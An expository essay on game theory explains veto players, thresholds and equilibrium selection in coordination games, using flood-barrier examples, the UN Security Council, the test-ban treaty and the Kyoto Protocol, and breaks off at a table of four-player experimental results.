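# Veto players and threshold effects in coordination games

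## The two-action coordination game and what it leaves out

In a coordination game, each party does best by matching what the others do, so all of them can end up worse off simply because each doubts the rest. Coordination games belong to game theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes as the study of choices in which one agent's best action depends on what it expects other agents to do. Neighbours who drain a shared field face such a game, and so do states negotiating a treaty that needs every signature.

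In many of these cases a single refusal stops everyone. Game theorists call a player with that power a veto player, meaning one who belongs to every set of players able to bring about the joint outcome. In other cases the outcome depends on how many players cooperate or consent. The threshold is the smallest number k of the n players who must do so, and a refusal stops the project only if it leaves fewer than k willing players. Studies of both usually start with a game with two players and two actions, which explains one important way cooperation fails but is too small to capture most of the others.

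### Two towns and a flood barrier

Suppose two towns must each decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to help build a shared flood barrier. The barrier goes up only if both take part, and it is worth 50 to each town. Taking part costs a town 20, even if the other stays out.

The towns are the players. *The strategy dynamics of collective systems* (Valencia-Romero and Grogan, 2024) defines a strategy as a player's complete plan of action, covering whatever the other players might do. When everyone decides once and at the same time, a strategy is just a single action, here "take part" or "refuse". A payoff is a number that measures how much a player values a given combination of strategies. The table gives town A's payoff first in each cell.

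| | Town B takes part | Town B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Town A takes part** | 30, 30 | −20, 0 |
| **Town A refuses** | 0, −20 | 0, 0 |

A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against a particular choice by the others. If B takes part, A's best response is to take part, since 30 is more than 0. If B refuses, A's best response is to refuse, since 0 is more than −20. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which every player's strategy is a best response to the others', so nobody gains by changing strategy alone. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, called this an equilibrium point and proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one, provided players may choose at random between their actions.

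The barrier game has two equilibria in which neither town randomises: both take part, or both refuse. If both refuse, each would gain 30 by changing together, but either would lose 20 by changing alone.

### How confident a town has to be

Let p be the probability that A assigns to B's taking part. If A takes part, it expects 30p − 20(1 − p) = 50p − 20. If it refuses, it gets 0. So A should take part when p is above 0.4 and refuse when p is below it. At 0.4 it is indifferent. This threshold is the cost of the barrier divided by its benefit, 20/50, so a cheaper barrier would lower it.

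In a third equilibrium, each town takes part with probability 0.4, which leaves the other indifferent between taking part and refusing. The barrier goes up only 16 per cent of the time, and 48 per cent of the time one town takes part alone and loses its 20. Each town's average payoff is 0, the same as it would get by refusing.

Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt, after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau in which hunters can catch a deer only if all stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to chase a hare. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, gives it these payoffs: 4 for hunting stag together, 0 for hunting stag alone, and 3 for hunting hare whatever the other does. A hunter should hunt stag only if 4p exceeds 3, so the indifference belief is 0.75. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt either animal should therefore hunt hare. A town that is equally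 unsure about the other should take part in the barrier, because it expects to gain 5. Both games have the same pair of equilibria, but a hunter needs to be much more confident than a town that the other will cooperate.

The indifference belief also leaves open how players come to change their expectations. Skyrms notes that for hare hunters to become stag hunters, each must change its mind about what the other will do, and that the standard theory of rational choice doesn't explain how or why that happens. Two towns that have gone without a barrier for decades are in this position, since each has good evidence that the other will refuse again.

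### Which equilibrium to expect

The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two criteria for choosing between equilibria. One is payoff dominance, where one equilibrium dominates another if it is better for every player. In the barrier game, taking part payoff-dominates refusing, with a payoff of 30 rather than 0.

Risk dominance concerns how much a player stands to lose by misjudging the other. In a game with two players and two actions each, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the players' losses from abandoning it alone (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993, *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*). A town loses 30 by abandoning a working barrier and 20 by abandoning joint refusal, so the products are 30 × 30 = 900 and 20 × 20 = 400. Taking part is therefore risk-dominant as well.

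If the cost of taking part rises from 20 to 30, both towns still gain 20 each from the barrier, so taking part remains payoff-dominant. But the products are now 20 × 20 = 400 for taking part and 30 × 30 = 900 for refusing, so refusing is now risk-dominant, and the indifference belief rises to 0.6. The payoff-dominant and risk-dominant actions differ at any cost between 25 and 50. In symmetric games like this one, the risk-dominant action is the one a player would choose if it thought the other player was equally likely to take either action.

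Harsanyi and Selten ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance although, as van Damme and Carlsson note, the pair knew its justification was questionable. The argument for this ranking is that players who could talk would agree on the better equilibrium and, knowing this, can reach it without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson counter with a bet that wins you $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and loses you $90,000 if the stranger declines. Accepting makes sense only if you are more than 90 per cent sure that the stranger will accept. Van Damme and Carlsson expect many people to hesitate, even after a conversation.

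Their case for risk dominance in two-player games starts from slight uncertainty about payoffs. Suppose each town has only a rough private estimate of the cost, which could be almost anything. A town whose estimate is above 50 refuses, whatever it expects its neighbour to do. A town whose estimate is just under 50 thinks its neighbour's estimate is about as likely as not to be higher, so it sees at most an even chance that the neighbour will take part. At that cost it would need to be nearly certain of its neighbour, so it refuses too. The same reasoning applies to slightly lower estimates, down to 25, where an even chance is enough. It also works upward to 25 from costs below zero, where a town takes part regardless. Slight uncertainty about payoffs therefore rules out everything but the risk-dominant action, which is to refuse above 25 and take part below it.

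I find no reason in any of this to think the matter closed.

 

Van Damme and Carlsson show that the rival theories of equilibrium selection generally give different answers when there are more than two players. Even with two players, risk dominance can fail to select an equilibrium. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, reproduces a textbook version with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, which puts the indifference belief at exactly one half. The textbook still calls contributing the "sensible" choice, a judgement that rests on payoff dominance alone.

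### Fear and free-riding

In *Organizing Groups for Collective Action*, Dawes, Orbell and colleagues (1986) distinguish two reasons people refuse to join collective projects. A player may hope to enjoy what the others achieve without contributing (free-riding), or may expect the effort to fail and not want to lose a contribution (being "suckered").

Payoffs distinguish fear from greed. Fear is the loss a player avoids by refusing when the other refuses. Greed, the usual name for the temptation to free-ride, is what a player gains by refusing when the other cooperates. Valencia-Romero and Grogan measure both as differences between payoffs before rescaling them. In the barrier game, fear is 0 − (−20) = 20 and greed is 0 − 30 = −30. Negative greed means that a town would lose by refusing when the other cooperates.

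The barrier could also work in two other ways. In the first, one town's work is enough to protect both. In the second, each town's half gives each town protection worth 25, and taking part costs 30.

| | Both take part | Lone participant | Refuser whose neighbour takes part | Both refuse | Fear | Greed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both towns needed | 30 | −20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | −30 |
| One town is enough | 30 | 30 | 50 | 0 | −30 | 20 |
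| Each half works by itself | 20 | −5 | 25 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Peña and Nöldeke (2023), in *Cooperative dilemmas with binary actions and multiple players*, classify the standard games this way, and *Fairness over Equality* (2026) uses the same test. The stag hunt contains only fear. The game of chicken, also called the snowdrift game, contains only greed, as does the version in which one town is enough. The prisoner's dilemma, in which refusing gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, contains both, as does the version with two independent halves.

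Neither player can free-ride in the stag hunt because the joint benefit is lost if either one refuses. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described a class of goods whose total supply equals the smallest individual contribution, like a chain in which each person is responsible for one link. Each individual then "has a veto on the total to be provided". Reassurance can therefore be enough in a stag hunt, since a town that is convinced its neighbour will take part wants to take part too. In the prisoner's dilemma, a town with the same conviction is still 5 better off refusing.

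Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Skyrms takes a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. After every round there is a 0.6 chance of another, so the players expect 2.5 rounds. Two conditional cooperators, who cooperate until the other defects and then defect for good, get 7.5 each. Someone who always defects against a conditional cooperator gets 7, so there is no longer a gain from exploiting one. But two constant defectors get 5 each, and a conditional cooperator who meets one gets only 4. The remaining reason to defect is the risk that the other player will, and conditional cooperation is the better choice only for a player who is more than two-thirds sure of meeting another conditional cooperator.

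In large groups the two motives are harder to tell apart. David Hume wrote in 1739 that two neighbours could agree to drain a meadow but a thousand people could not. Skyrms reads this as a stag hunt that gets harder as more people have to trust one another. Cullity, in *The Free Rider Problem*, sees free-riding in Hume's explanation that each person "would lay the whole burden on others". Both readings seem right about part of the passage, since the project ends if one of two neighbours stays away, while a group of a thousand may well dig the drain without any one member.

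### What the table has no room for

Whether a refusal stops a project, and what the refuser loses by it, depends on facts that the two-by-two table leaves out. This is a bigger difficulty than the number of outcomes, which rises from four with two players to 1,024 with ten, each choosing between two actions. The theory of vetoes and thresholds developed around five questions about the missing facts.

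With two towns, requiring everyone to take part is the same as requiring at least two. With three towns, the two rules differ. If any two are enough, a town that expects both others to take part can refuse and still collect 50, while a town that expects neither to take part fears losing its 20. A town expects to be pivotal, meaning that its own choice decides the outcome, only if it expects exactly one other to take part. Bolle and Spiller (2016), in *Not efficient but payoff dominant*, place the stag hunt at one end of a family of such games, where all n players must contribute. At the other end is the volunteer's dilemma, where one contributor is enough and each player would rather it were someone else.

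Both towns in the table have the same power to stop the barrier, but in other cases one party matters more than another. Suppose five towns share the coast, and the barrier needs the town at the river mouth plus any two of the others. The number of participants alone doesn't determine whether the barrier can be built, because three towns are enough only if they include the one at the river mouth.

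The two-action game leaves out the possibility that the other players can go on without the refuser. Brooks raises this point against Hirshleifer's own illustration, a low-lying island where the sea comes in over the lowest dyke. If two owners split a square island, one of them can wall in his own half by building three lengths of dyke instead of two, and he stays dry whatever his neighbour does. Such an outside option, meaning what a player can do on its own if agreement fails, also changes the original decision. If a town could protect itself for 35, its safe payoff would rise from 0 to 15, and it would join the shared barrier only if 50p − 20 exceeded 15. The indifference belief would rise from 0.4 to 0.7. A good alternative therefore reduces the harm a town suffers from a refusal, but also makes the town more likely to refuse.

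The two-action game leaves out payments that could persuade a refuser to join. Suppose the barrier is worth only 10 to town B, which still has to spend 20. B refuses, although the barrier would leave the two towns 20 better off in total. A could fix this by paying B between 10 and 30. Nash's theory assumes that players act independently, without communicating or forming coalitions, and he suggested writing any transfers into the game itself. That means adding offers and replies. Once a refusal can attract an offer, a town that would gain from the barrier anyway may hold out for a larger share.

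The two-town game ends after one decision, so a town that refuses can't be punished by its neighbour later. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (van Elteren and Kleshnina, 2026) models bodies that decide by consensus, where a member may let through a proposal it opposes because a veto would put future cooperation at risk. Proposers can also ask for less to avoid a veto. The towns have only two choices, but members of these bodies can support a proposal, veto it, or stand aside, which means neither supporting nor blocking it. Doing nothing therefore lets a proposal pass in a consensus body, whereas either town can stop the barrier by doing nothing.

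## What makes someone a veto player

The barrier on the five-town coast needs the agreement of the town at the river mouth and any two others. No headcount can describe this rule, but a simple game can, because it specifies for every set of players whether their agreement would be enough. Freixas and Kurz (2014), in *The golden number and Fibonacci sequences in the design of voting structures*, define a simple game as a set of players and a list of winning coalitions that meet three conditions: all the players together win, the empty set loses, and adding a player to a winning coalition never makes it lose. A "coalition" here is any set of players, even if they have never spoken to one another.

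A winning coalition is minimal if it needs every one of its members to win. The five towns have six minimal winning coalitions, each made up of the river-mouth town and two of the other four. These six describe the whole game, since a set of towns wins exactly when it contains one of them.

*Computability of simple games* (2011) defines a veto player as someone who belongs to every winning coalition. It is enough to check the minimal winning coalitions, and among the five towns only the river-mouth town belongs to all of them. The political scientist George Tsebelis uses the same term for any person or body whose agreement is needed to change a policy.

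A blocking set is a set of players whose refusal leaves the rest unable to win. A veto player is a single player who forms a blocking set alone. The river-mouth town is a veto player because it can block the barrier by itself. Any three of the other towns can also block it together, because they would leave the river-mouth town with only one partner, which is too few.

### How many refusals it takes

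Under a k-of-n rule, a project fails if fewer than k of the n players are willing, so it takes n − k + 1 refusers to block it. If three of four towns must agree to a barrier, any two can stop it. If seven of ten must agree, it takes four.

A single player can block success only when n − k + 1 = 1, which means k = n. So if success depends only on how many players participate, either every player has a veto or nobody does. Lowering the threshold from ten of ten to nine of ten removes all ten vetoes.

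### Dictators, chairs and pivotal players

A dictator can win alone, and nobody can win without the dictator. Freixas and Kurz call a player who can win alone a passer, so a dictator is both a veto player and a passer. The river-mouth town is only a veto player, since it can stop the barrier but needs two partners to build it.

A chair with a casting vote can be mistaken for a veto player. Suppose four people decide by majority and the chair breaks ties. The chair wins with any one ally, but the other three can win without the chair. Freixas and Kurz call this a semi-veto, meaning that the player belongs to every winning coalition except the one made up of everyone else. Their examples include the three Soviet officials who each had a "nuclear suitcase". Any two could authorise a launch, so none of them could prevent it alone.

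Whether a player is pivotal depends on the others' choices as well as on the rule. If three of four towns must agree and exactly two have done so, each of the remaining two can complete the barrier by agreeing, yet neither has a veto. A veto player is also often not pivotal. If three of the four ordinary towns on the five-town coast have already refused, the river-mouth town's answer makes no difference.

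### Putting a number on it

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a measure of these differences in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954). They worried that a voting system could hide a bias its designers never intended. Their measure assumes that the players agree one at a time, with every order equally likely. In each order, one player's agreement turns a losing coalition into a winning one. A player's Shapley–Shubik index is the share of orders in which that player's agreement does this.

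Four towns can agree in 24 different orders. If any three are enough, the third to agree always completes the coalition, so each town's index is one quarter. Now suppose that town 1 must be among the three:

- If town 1 agrees first or second, the third town to agree completes the coalition.
- If town 1 agrees third, it completes the coalition itself.
- If town 1 agrees last, the other three have not been enough without it, so again it completes the coalition.

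Town 1 is therefore decisive in 12 of the 24 orders and has an index of one half. The other three towns share the remaining 12 orders equally, so each has an index of one sixth.

The tie-breaking chair has the same index, one half. A chair who agrees first still needs an ally, and one who agrees last joins after the other three have already won, so the chair is decisive only when agreeing second or third. Each of the others has an index of one sixth.

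Yet the two positions differ a great deal. *A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover 2003) describes two measures, suggested by the sociologist James Coleman, that distinguish them. Four players can vote yes or no in 16 combinations, which are treated as equally likely. A player's power to prevent action is the share of passing combinations that it could have defeated by switching its vote. Its power to initiate action is the share of failing combinations that it could have made pass by switching.

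| Rule for four players | Player 1's Shapley–Shubik index | Votes that succeed, of 16 | Player 1's power to prevent | Player 1's power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any three | 1/4 | 5 | 3/5 | 3/11 |
| Three, including player 1 | 1/2 | 4 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Majority, player 1 breaks ties | 1/2 | 8 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

A player is a veto player exactly when their power to prevent is 1. The veto player can rescue only a third of failed proposals, whereas the chair can rescue three quarters.

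As Felsenthal and Machover explain, the index also assumes that the winners divide a fixed prize, and it estimates each player's share. Coleman objected that most collective decisions have no such prize, and the barrier has none, since it is worth 50 to every town, whoever helped to build it. The index ignores costs, abstention, diplomatic skill and preferences. A town that badly wants the barrier has the same index as one that dislikes it, provided they hold the same position under the rule. Felsenthal and Machover defend leaving out preferences and diplomacy by comparing equal voting power to equality before the law, which concerns formal rights and not results. Their defence supports using such measures to judge a rule, but gives little reason to use them to predict who will get their way, let alone how much a veto holder will gain.

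### The Security Council

The UN Security Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten elected ones. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, quoted in the United Nations' *Voting System*, a non-procedural decision needs nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". If every member votes yes or no, a minimal winning coalition consists of the five permanent members and any four elected members. There are 210 such coalitions, and every permanent member belongs to all of them. The elected members can also block a resolution, but it takes seven of them.

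The Security Council's voting rule can also be written as weights and a quota, with no explicit veto. *Towards a Switching-Algebraic Theory of Weighted Monotone Voting Systems* (2023) gives each permanent member a weight of 7 and each elected member a weight of 1, and sets the quota at 39. Without any one permanent member, the other members' weights total only 38. *On a Class of Threshold Public Goods Games* (Bolle, 2014) gives the general test: where weights decide the outcome, a player is "irreplaceable" if everyone else's weights add up to less than the quota.

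A member's voting weight can overstate its influence. In the European Economic Community of 1958, France, West Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, and Luxembourg had 1, with a quota of 12. Luxembourg's vote could matter only if the other members in favor had exactly 11 votes, which was impossible because their weights were all even.

The permanent members' measured power depends heavily on the index used. *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* (Abe, 2026) puts the ratio of a permanent member's power to an elected member's at about 100 to 1 on the Shapley–Shubik index. The ratio is 10 to 1 on the Banzhaf index, which counts the ways of voting in which a member's switch would change the result. It is only 2.5 to 1 on the Deegan–Packel index, which divides power equally within each minimal winning coalition, because an elected member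 belongs to 84 of the 210 such coalitions. Abe points out that critics and supporters of a rule can each choose the index that suits them. The definition of a veto player involves no averaging, so it doesn't allow this choice.

Abstention is a harder problem for the definition. A permanent member that abstains does not block a resolution, despite the wording of Article 27. *Voting on resolution 2504 (2020), on Syrian humanitarian access* (Sievers and Daws, 2020) traces the practice to April 1946, when the Soviet Union abstained on a draft about Spain and the Council adopted it. The International Court of Justice endorsed the practice in 1971. Two years later the Council adopted resolution 344 with ten votes in favour, none from a permanent member. Four abstained and China did not take part.

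If a coalition is a set of yes voters, the ten elected members of the Security Council can win without any permanent member, because permanent members can abstain. No member then belongs to every winning coalition, so under a strict reading of the definition nobody on the Council has a veto. This problem arises because the definition allows only yes and no votes. When members can also abstain, a veto player is one whose vote against a proposal defeats it however the others vote. Equivalently, every set of members who let a resolution through, by voting yes or abstaining, must include all the permanent members. For an elected member, abstaining has the same effect as voting no, because neither adds to the nine yes votes a resolution needs.

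The Council's records also show how far holding a veto can come apart from being pivotal:

- In May 2015 the Council adopted resolution 2220, on small arms, with exactly nine votes in favour, as Sievers and Daws (2015), in *Resolution passed by minimum number of affirmative votes*, report. All nine supporters were pivotal, and at least four of them must have been elected members with no veto.
- The United States and Australia once voted against a draft on which five other members abstained. That left eight votes in favour, one short of nine. The Procedure of the UN Security Council, the website of Sievers and Daws's handbook, does not count the American vote as a veto, because the draft would have failed anyway.
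- On 17 September 2026 Russia and China voted against an American draft to extend UN monitoring of sanctions on Iran. There were 11 votes in favour and two abstentions, according to Massoud (2026), in *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*. Each of the two votes was enough to defeat the draft, so neither country could have saved it by changing its own vote alone.

### Two treaties

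Under Article XIV of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, the treaty enters into force only after 44 named states have ratified it. All 44 had nuclear power or research reactors and took part in the negotiations. These states form the only minimal winning coalition, so each has a veto over entry into force, and ratifications by other countries do not affect it. At the end of 2023, after Russia had withdrawn its ratification, nine of the 44 ratifications were missing, including those of the United States, China and India. None of the nine states could have brought the treaty into force alone, because the other eight also had to ratify it.

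The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set limits on greenhouse gas emissions, did not name any country as indispensable. It needed ratification by at least 55 parties, including industrialised countries that accounted for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Because a coalition had to meet both conditions, the rule is an example of what Valentiner and Volić (2025) call a product of two games in *The topology of simple games*. The requirement that a bill pass two chambers is another example. According to Bolle, the protocol easily met the condition on the number of parties, but the emissions condition was difficult to meet.

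The conference that adopted the protocol published each industrialised country's share of the 1990 total. The United States had 36.1 per cent, Russia 17.4, Japan 8.5, Germany 7.4 and Australia 2.1. The table shows the share that could still ratify after each refusal, and how much would remain if one more country stayed out.

| Countries that have refused | Share still available | Without Russia | Without Japan | Without Germany |
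|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 82.6 | 91.5 | 92.6 |
| United States | 63.9 | 46.5 | 55.4 | 56.5 |
| United States and Australia | 61.8 | 44.4 | 53.3 | 54.4 |

The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only if the industrialized countries that ratified it accounted for at least 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. At first no country had a veto, since even without the United States the others accounted for 63.9 per cent. When the United States withdrew in 2001, Russia gained a veto, because the remaining countries accounted for only 46.5 per cent without it. They could still pass the threshold without Japan, but by less than half a percentage point. Once Australia also refused to ratify, Japan's and Germany's ratifications each became necessary, but both countries had already ratified. Russia ratified in late 2004, and the protocol took effect the following February.

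The United States and Russia formed a minimal blocking set for the Kyoto Protocol because they could stop it together but neither could do so alone. Once one member of such a pair has refused for good, the other holds a veto. Bolle's method is to remove the players whose decisions are settled and then work out which coalitions of the remaining players win. Under a rule that requires k of n players to agree, every remaining player has a veto once n − k players have refused for good. For example, if three of four towns must agree to build a barrier and one has pulled out, each of the other three can stop it.

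### Where a veto comes from

The permanent members of the Security Council have vetoes because a rule grants them, and Russia had one over Kyoto because another country refused to join. The town at the river mouth has a veto because it controls something the project cannot do without. Bolle gives similar cases. NATO could not intervene in a large country without the United States, and a cartel often cannot form without the two largest firms in its industry.

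The formal definition covers all three kinds of veto, but they end in different ways. A veto given by rule ends only if the rule changes, and the holders may be able to prevent that. Under Article 108 of the UN Charter, no amendment takes effect until all five permanent members have ratified it. A veto that rests on skill or resources lasts until someone finds a substitute. A charity's only volunteer book-keeper loses the veto when a second joins, because either can then do the accounts. A veto that arises from others' refusals disappears if they change their minds. If the United States had returned to the Kyoto Protocol before Russia ratified, the share of emissions available without Russia would have risen from 46.5 to 82.6 per cent, and Russia's consent would no longer have been necessary.

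## Games in which k of n players must cooperate

The list of winning coalitions shows which groups of towns could build the barrier, but not whether those towns will choose to pay for it. *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods* (Palfrey and Rosenthal, 1984) introduced the standard model of this choice for projects that need a certain number of contributors. Each of n players simultaneously decides whether to pay a cost c. If at least k players pay, all n players receive a benefit G. If fewer than k pay, the project fails and, without a refund rule, the payers lose their money. Economists call this a binary threshold public good game because each player has two choices, the project needs at least k payers, and the benefit reaches non-payers too.

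Suppose four towns share the coast, with the usual gain of 50 and cost of 20. The table shows what a town gains by taking part instead of refusing, depending on how many of the other three take part.

| Towns needed | No others take part | One other | Two others | All three others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| 2 | −20 | 30 | −20 | −20 |
| 3 | −20 | −20 | 30 | −20 |
| 4 | −20 | −20 | −20 | 30 |

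Each row has a single 30, in the column where the town is pivotal. To the left of the 30, a town that takes part wastes its 20. To the right, it could free-ride, because the barrier goes up without it. As with two towns, a town's only reason to refuse in the volunteer's dilemma (the top row) is to free-ride, and its only reason in the stag hunt (the bottom row) is fear of wasting its 20. With a threshold of two or three, a town has both reasons.

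### Who takes part when not everyone has to

In a pure equilibrium, where no town randomises, the number of participants is either exactly k or, if k is more than 1, zero. With more than k participants, any one of them could leave and still have the barrier. With fewer than k but more than zero, the participants pay without getting the barrier. Four towns have four pure equilibria if one town is enough, seven if two are needed, five if three are needed, and two if all four are.

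As McBride (2003) notes, Palfrey and Rosenthal showed that an efficient equilibrium always exists when everyone knows the threshold, although inefficient ones can exist too. The difficulty is reaching an efficient equilibrium. If three of four towns must take part, there are four ways to choose the three, and each town prefers to be the one left out, since it then gets 50 instead of 30.

McBride predicts that a little uncertainty about the threshold raises participation if the benefit is large and lowers it if the benefit is small. Suppose the engineers think the barrier needs either two towns or three, with equal probability. If two towns have joined, a third has an even chance of being pivotal, which is worth 25 to it, so it pays the 20. Three towns take part, whereas two or three would if the threshold were known. If the barrier were worth only 30 to each town, that chance would be worth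 15 and no town would pay the 20, although two or three of them could have built the barrier if they had known the threshold.

### The chance of being pivotal

Towns that can't settle who will stay out may have to treat one another alike. In a symmetric equilibrium, every town takes part with the same probability p. Taking part costs a town 20 in every case and brings it an extra 50 only when it is pivotal, so the town is indifferent when its chance of being pivotal is 20/50, or 0.4. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, write this condition for any n and k:

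C(n−1, k−1) × p^(k−1) × (1 − p)^(n−k) = c/G

The left side is the probability that exactly k − 1 of the other n − 1 players take part. C(n−1, k−1) counts the ways of picking those k − 1 players.

When all n towns must take part, the condition becomes p^(n−1) = c/G, so p = (c/G)^(1/(n−1)). This p is also the confidence a town needs in each of the others before it takes part. At c/G = 0.4, it is 0.40 with two towns, about 0.74 with four, 0.90 with ten and 0.99 with a hundred. The required chance that all the others take part stays at 0.4, so a town must be surer of each one as the group grows.

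This calculation assumes that the towns decide independently. If three towns would all follow the advice of one regional engineer, the fourth needs only 0.4 confidence in the engineer. A town can rely on ten neighbours who will move together much more easily than on ten who decide independently.

When one town is enough, the condition becomes (1 − p)^(n−1) = c/G. Each town takes part with probability 0.60 if there are two towns, 0.26 if there are four and 0.10 if there are ten. The chance that at least one takes part falls from 84 to 71 to 64 per cent. However, *A Behavioral Theory of Equilibrium Selection* (Bolle, 2017) reviews several experiments on the volunteer's dilemma and reports that larger groups did not succeed less often.

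With three of four towns needed, the condition is 3p²(1 − p) = 0.4, which has two solutions, near 0.54 and 0.78. A town is unlikely to be pivotal if the others rarely or nearly always take part. Its chance of being pivotal peaks at 0.44, when the others each take part two-thirds of the time, and equals 0.4 once on each side of that peak. When p is 0.78, the barrier goes up 79 per cent of the time and each town averages 23.9. When p is 0.54, it goes up 37 per cent of the time and each town averages 7.7.

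Only the higher solution is stable. If participation slips a little below 0.78, each town is more likely to be pivotal and has more reason to join. If it slips below 0.54, the tipping point, each town is less likely to be pivotal, and participation slides to zero. *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* (Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke, 2013) shows how to see this without solving any equation, by counting how often the gains from taking part change sign as more of the others take part. The number of solutions equals that count or is smaller by an even number. The row for three of four towns goes from −20 to 30 and back, which is two sign changes, so it has two solutions or none. The row for four of four changes sign once, so it has exactly one solution, which is a tipping point.

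Adding a town can remove both solutions. If any three of five towns are enough, a town's chance of being pivotal never exceeds 0.375. This is below the 0.4 needed for a town to take part, so the only symmetric equilibrium is the one in which nobody does. The barrier still needs only three towns, but if the towns cannot agree on who will join, they no longer have an equilibrium in which it is built.

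Nöldeke and Peña prove that, for any fixed threshold above one, the participation rate, the chance of success and the average payoff in the best symmetric equilibrium all fall as the group grows. With a threshold of six and a cost of one-fifth of the benefit, cooperation can last in groups of up to 22 and disappears at 23. This supports the economist Mancur Olson's 1965 claim that larger groups do less to further their common interests. The result depends on all players using the same strategy, though. Three of the five towns can still build the barrier if all five know which three will contribute.

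### Why middling thresholds can do worst

*Revenue Equivalence of the Volunteer's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt Game* (Bolle, 2014) shows that, under two principles for selecting an equilibrium, each player's expected payoff is the same whether one cooperator is enough or all are needed, and lower at every threshold in between. *A Note on Payoff Equivalence of the Volunteer's Dilemma* states the result for players who differ in cost, benefit and importance to the project. The table applies the result to the four towns, using the best symmetric equilibrium at each threshold. The last column gives the average payoff if the towns could instead agree on exactly who takes part.

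| Towns needed | Chance that each takes part | Chance of a barrier | Average payoff | Average payoff with agreed roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 71% | 30 | 45 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 63% | 22.3 | 40 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 79% | 23.9 | 35 |
| 4 | 1 | 100% | 30 | 30 |

When one town is enough, a town is sure to get 30 if it takes part. Its average is also 30, because it is indifferent between taking part and refusing. When all four towns are needed and all take part, each gets 30. When two or three are needed, a town that takes part gets 30 only if enough others do too. Sometimes they don't, so its average is below 30, and refusing does no better.

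As the last column shows, when the towns agree on roles, every increase in the threshold leaves them worse off, because more of them have to pay. Bolle's result that the middle thresholds do worst holds only for towns that can't agree on roles. Unanimity has an advantage for those towns because everyone must pay, so there are no roles to agree on.

De Jaegher (2020), in *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games*, studies an evolutionary model in which players don't calculate and whichever behaviour earns more becomes more common. Members of a large population keep meeting in random groups. Cooperation can last only if a cooperator's chance of being pivotal can reach c/G. The highest possible chance is 1 when k = 1 or k = n and lower for thresholds in between, because a random group's makeup is most predictable when almost no one or almost everyone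 in the population cooperates.

With five towns, a town's highest chance of being pivotal is 1 if the barrier needs one or five of them, 0.42 if it needs two or four, and 0.375 if it needs three. At the barrier's usual cost, where c/G is 0.4, cooperation can therefore last at every threshold except three. Raising the requirement from three towns to four would make a barrier possible.

When four of five players must cooperate, cooperation grows only if more than about 68 per cent of the population already cooperates. The figure is about 80 per cent when all five must cooperate and 18 per cent when only two must. Lowering the threshold from three to two is therefore a much safer way to encourage cooperation than raising it to four. De Jaegher points out that simulations in which players meet only their neighbours on a network have found the opposite pattern, with most cooperation at intermediate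 thresholds, because clusters of cooperators help one another most there.

### Towns that need different numbers

So far every town has needed the same number of participants, but the number can differ between towns. Suppose each town can build its own sea wall for 20 and gains 50 if it is safe. A town is safe only if it has a wall and enough walls stand along the coast. Town A needs only its own wall, B needs two walls in total, C needs three and D needs four.

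A builds regardless of what the others do. B can work this out and builds too, C can count on A and B, and D can count on all three. D needs every town on the coast to build. If all four towns were in that position, each would need 0.74 confidence in each of the others. Here, D can safely build as long as the others understand their own interests.

Now suppose that B turns out to lie lower than anyone thought and needs three walls. A still builds. B and C each need the other to build, so they are in a two-player stag hunt, and D has to wait for both. The change in B's need barely affects the average of the towns' needs, but it leaves a gap in the sequence, so B, C and D may not build.

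### What the selection theories predict

The usual criteria for choosing between equilibria give different answers when all players must cooperate. Payoff dominance favours the equilibrium in which everyone takes part. The argument from slightly uncertain costs, which van Damme and Carlsson made for two players and economists now call the theory of global games, becomes much less favourable to that equilibrium as the group grows.

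Suppose each of n towns has a rough private estimate of the cost and takes part if the estimate is below some cut-off. A town whose estimate falls exactly on the cut-off is equally likely to hold any rank among the n estimates. All the others take part only if its estimate is the highest, which has probability 1/n, so the cut-off lies where c/G equals 1/n. For a barrier worth 50, the cut-off is 25 for two towns, as before, 12.50 for four and 5 for ten. At a cost of 20, the theory selects a barrier for two towns and no barrier for three or more.

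Bolle also finds that nobody contributes in his four-player stag hunts. He explains that the method doesn't carry over to lower thresholds because it requires that more participation by others never make taking part less attractive. In the rows for one, two or three towns, taking part becomes less attractive once enough others participate to meet the threshold by themselves.

### Four-player experiments

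Spiller and Bolle (2017), in *Experimental investigations of binary threshold public good games*, tested these predictions with sixteen games, combining four thresholds with four sets of costs and benefits. In each of more than 50 sessions, eight people played 32 rounds, eight rounds at each threshold. The computer assigned players to new groups of four every round and afterwards showed them how many had contributed, but not who.

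In one set of games, half the players had twice as much at stake as the rest, but the cost was 0.4 of the benefit for every player, as it is for the towns. The table compares the players' contribution rates with the best symmetric equilibrium. The last column shows how often groups would have succeeded if members had chosen independently at those rates.

| Contributors needed | Best symmetric equilibrium | Players with lower stakes | Players with higher stakes | Implied success |
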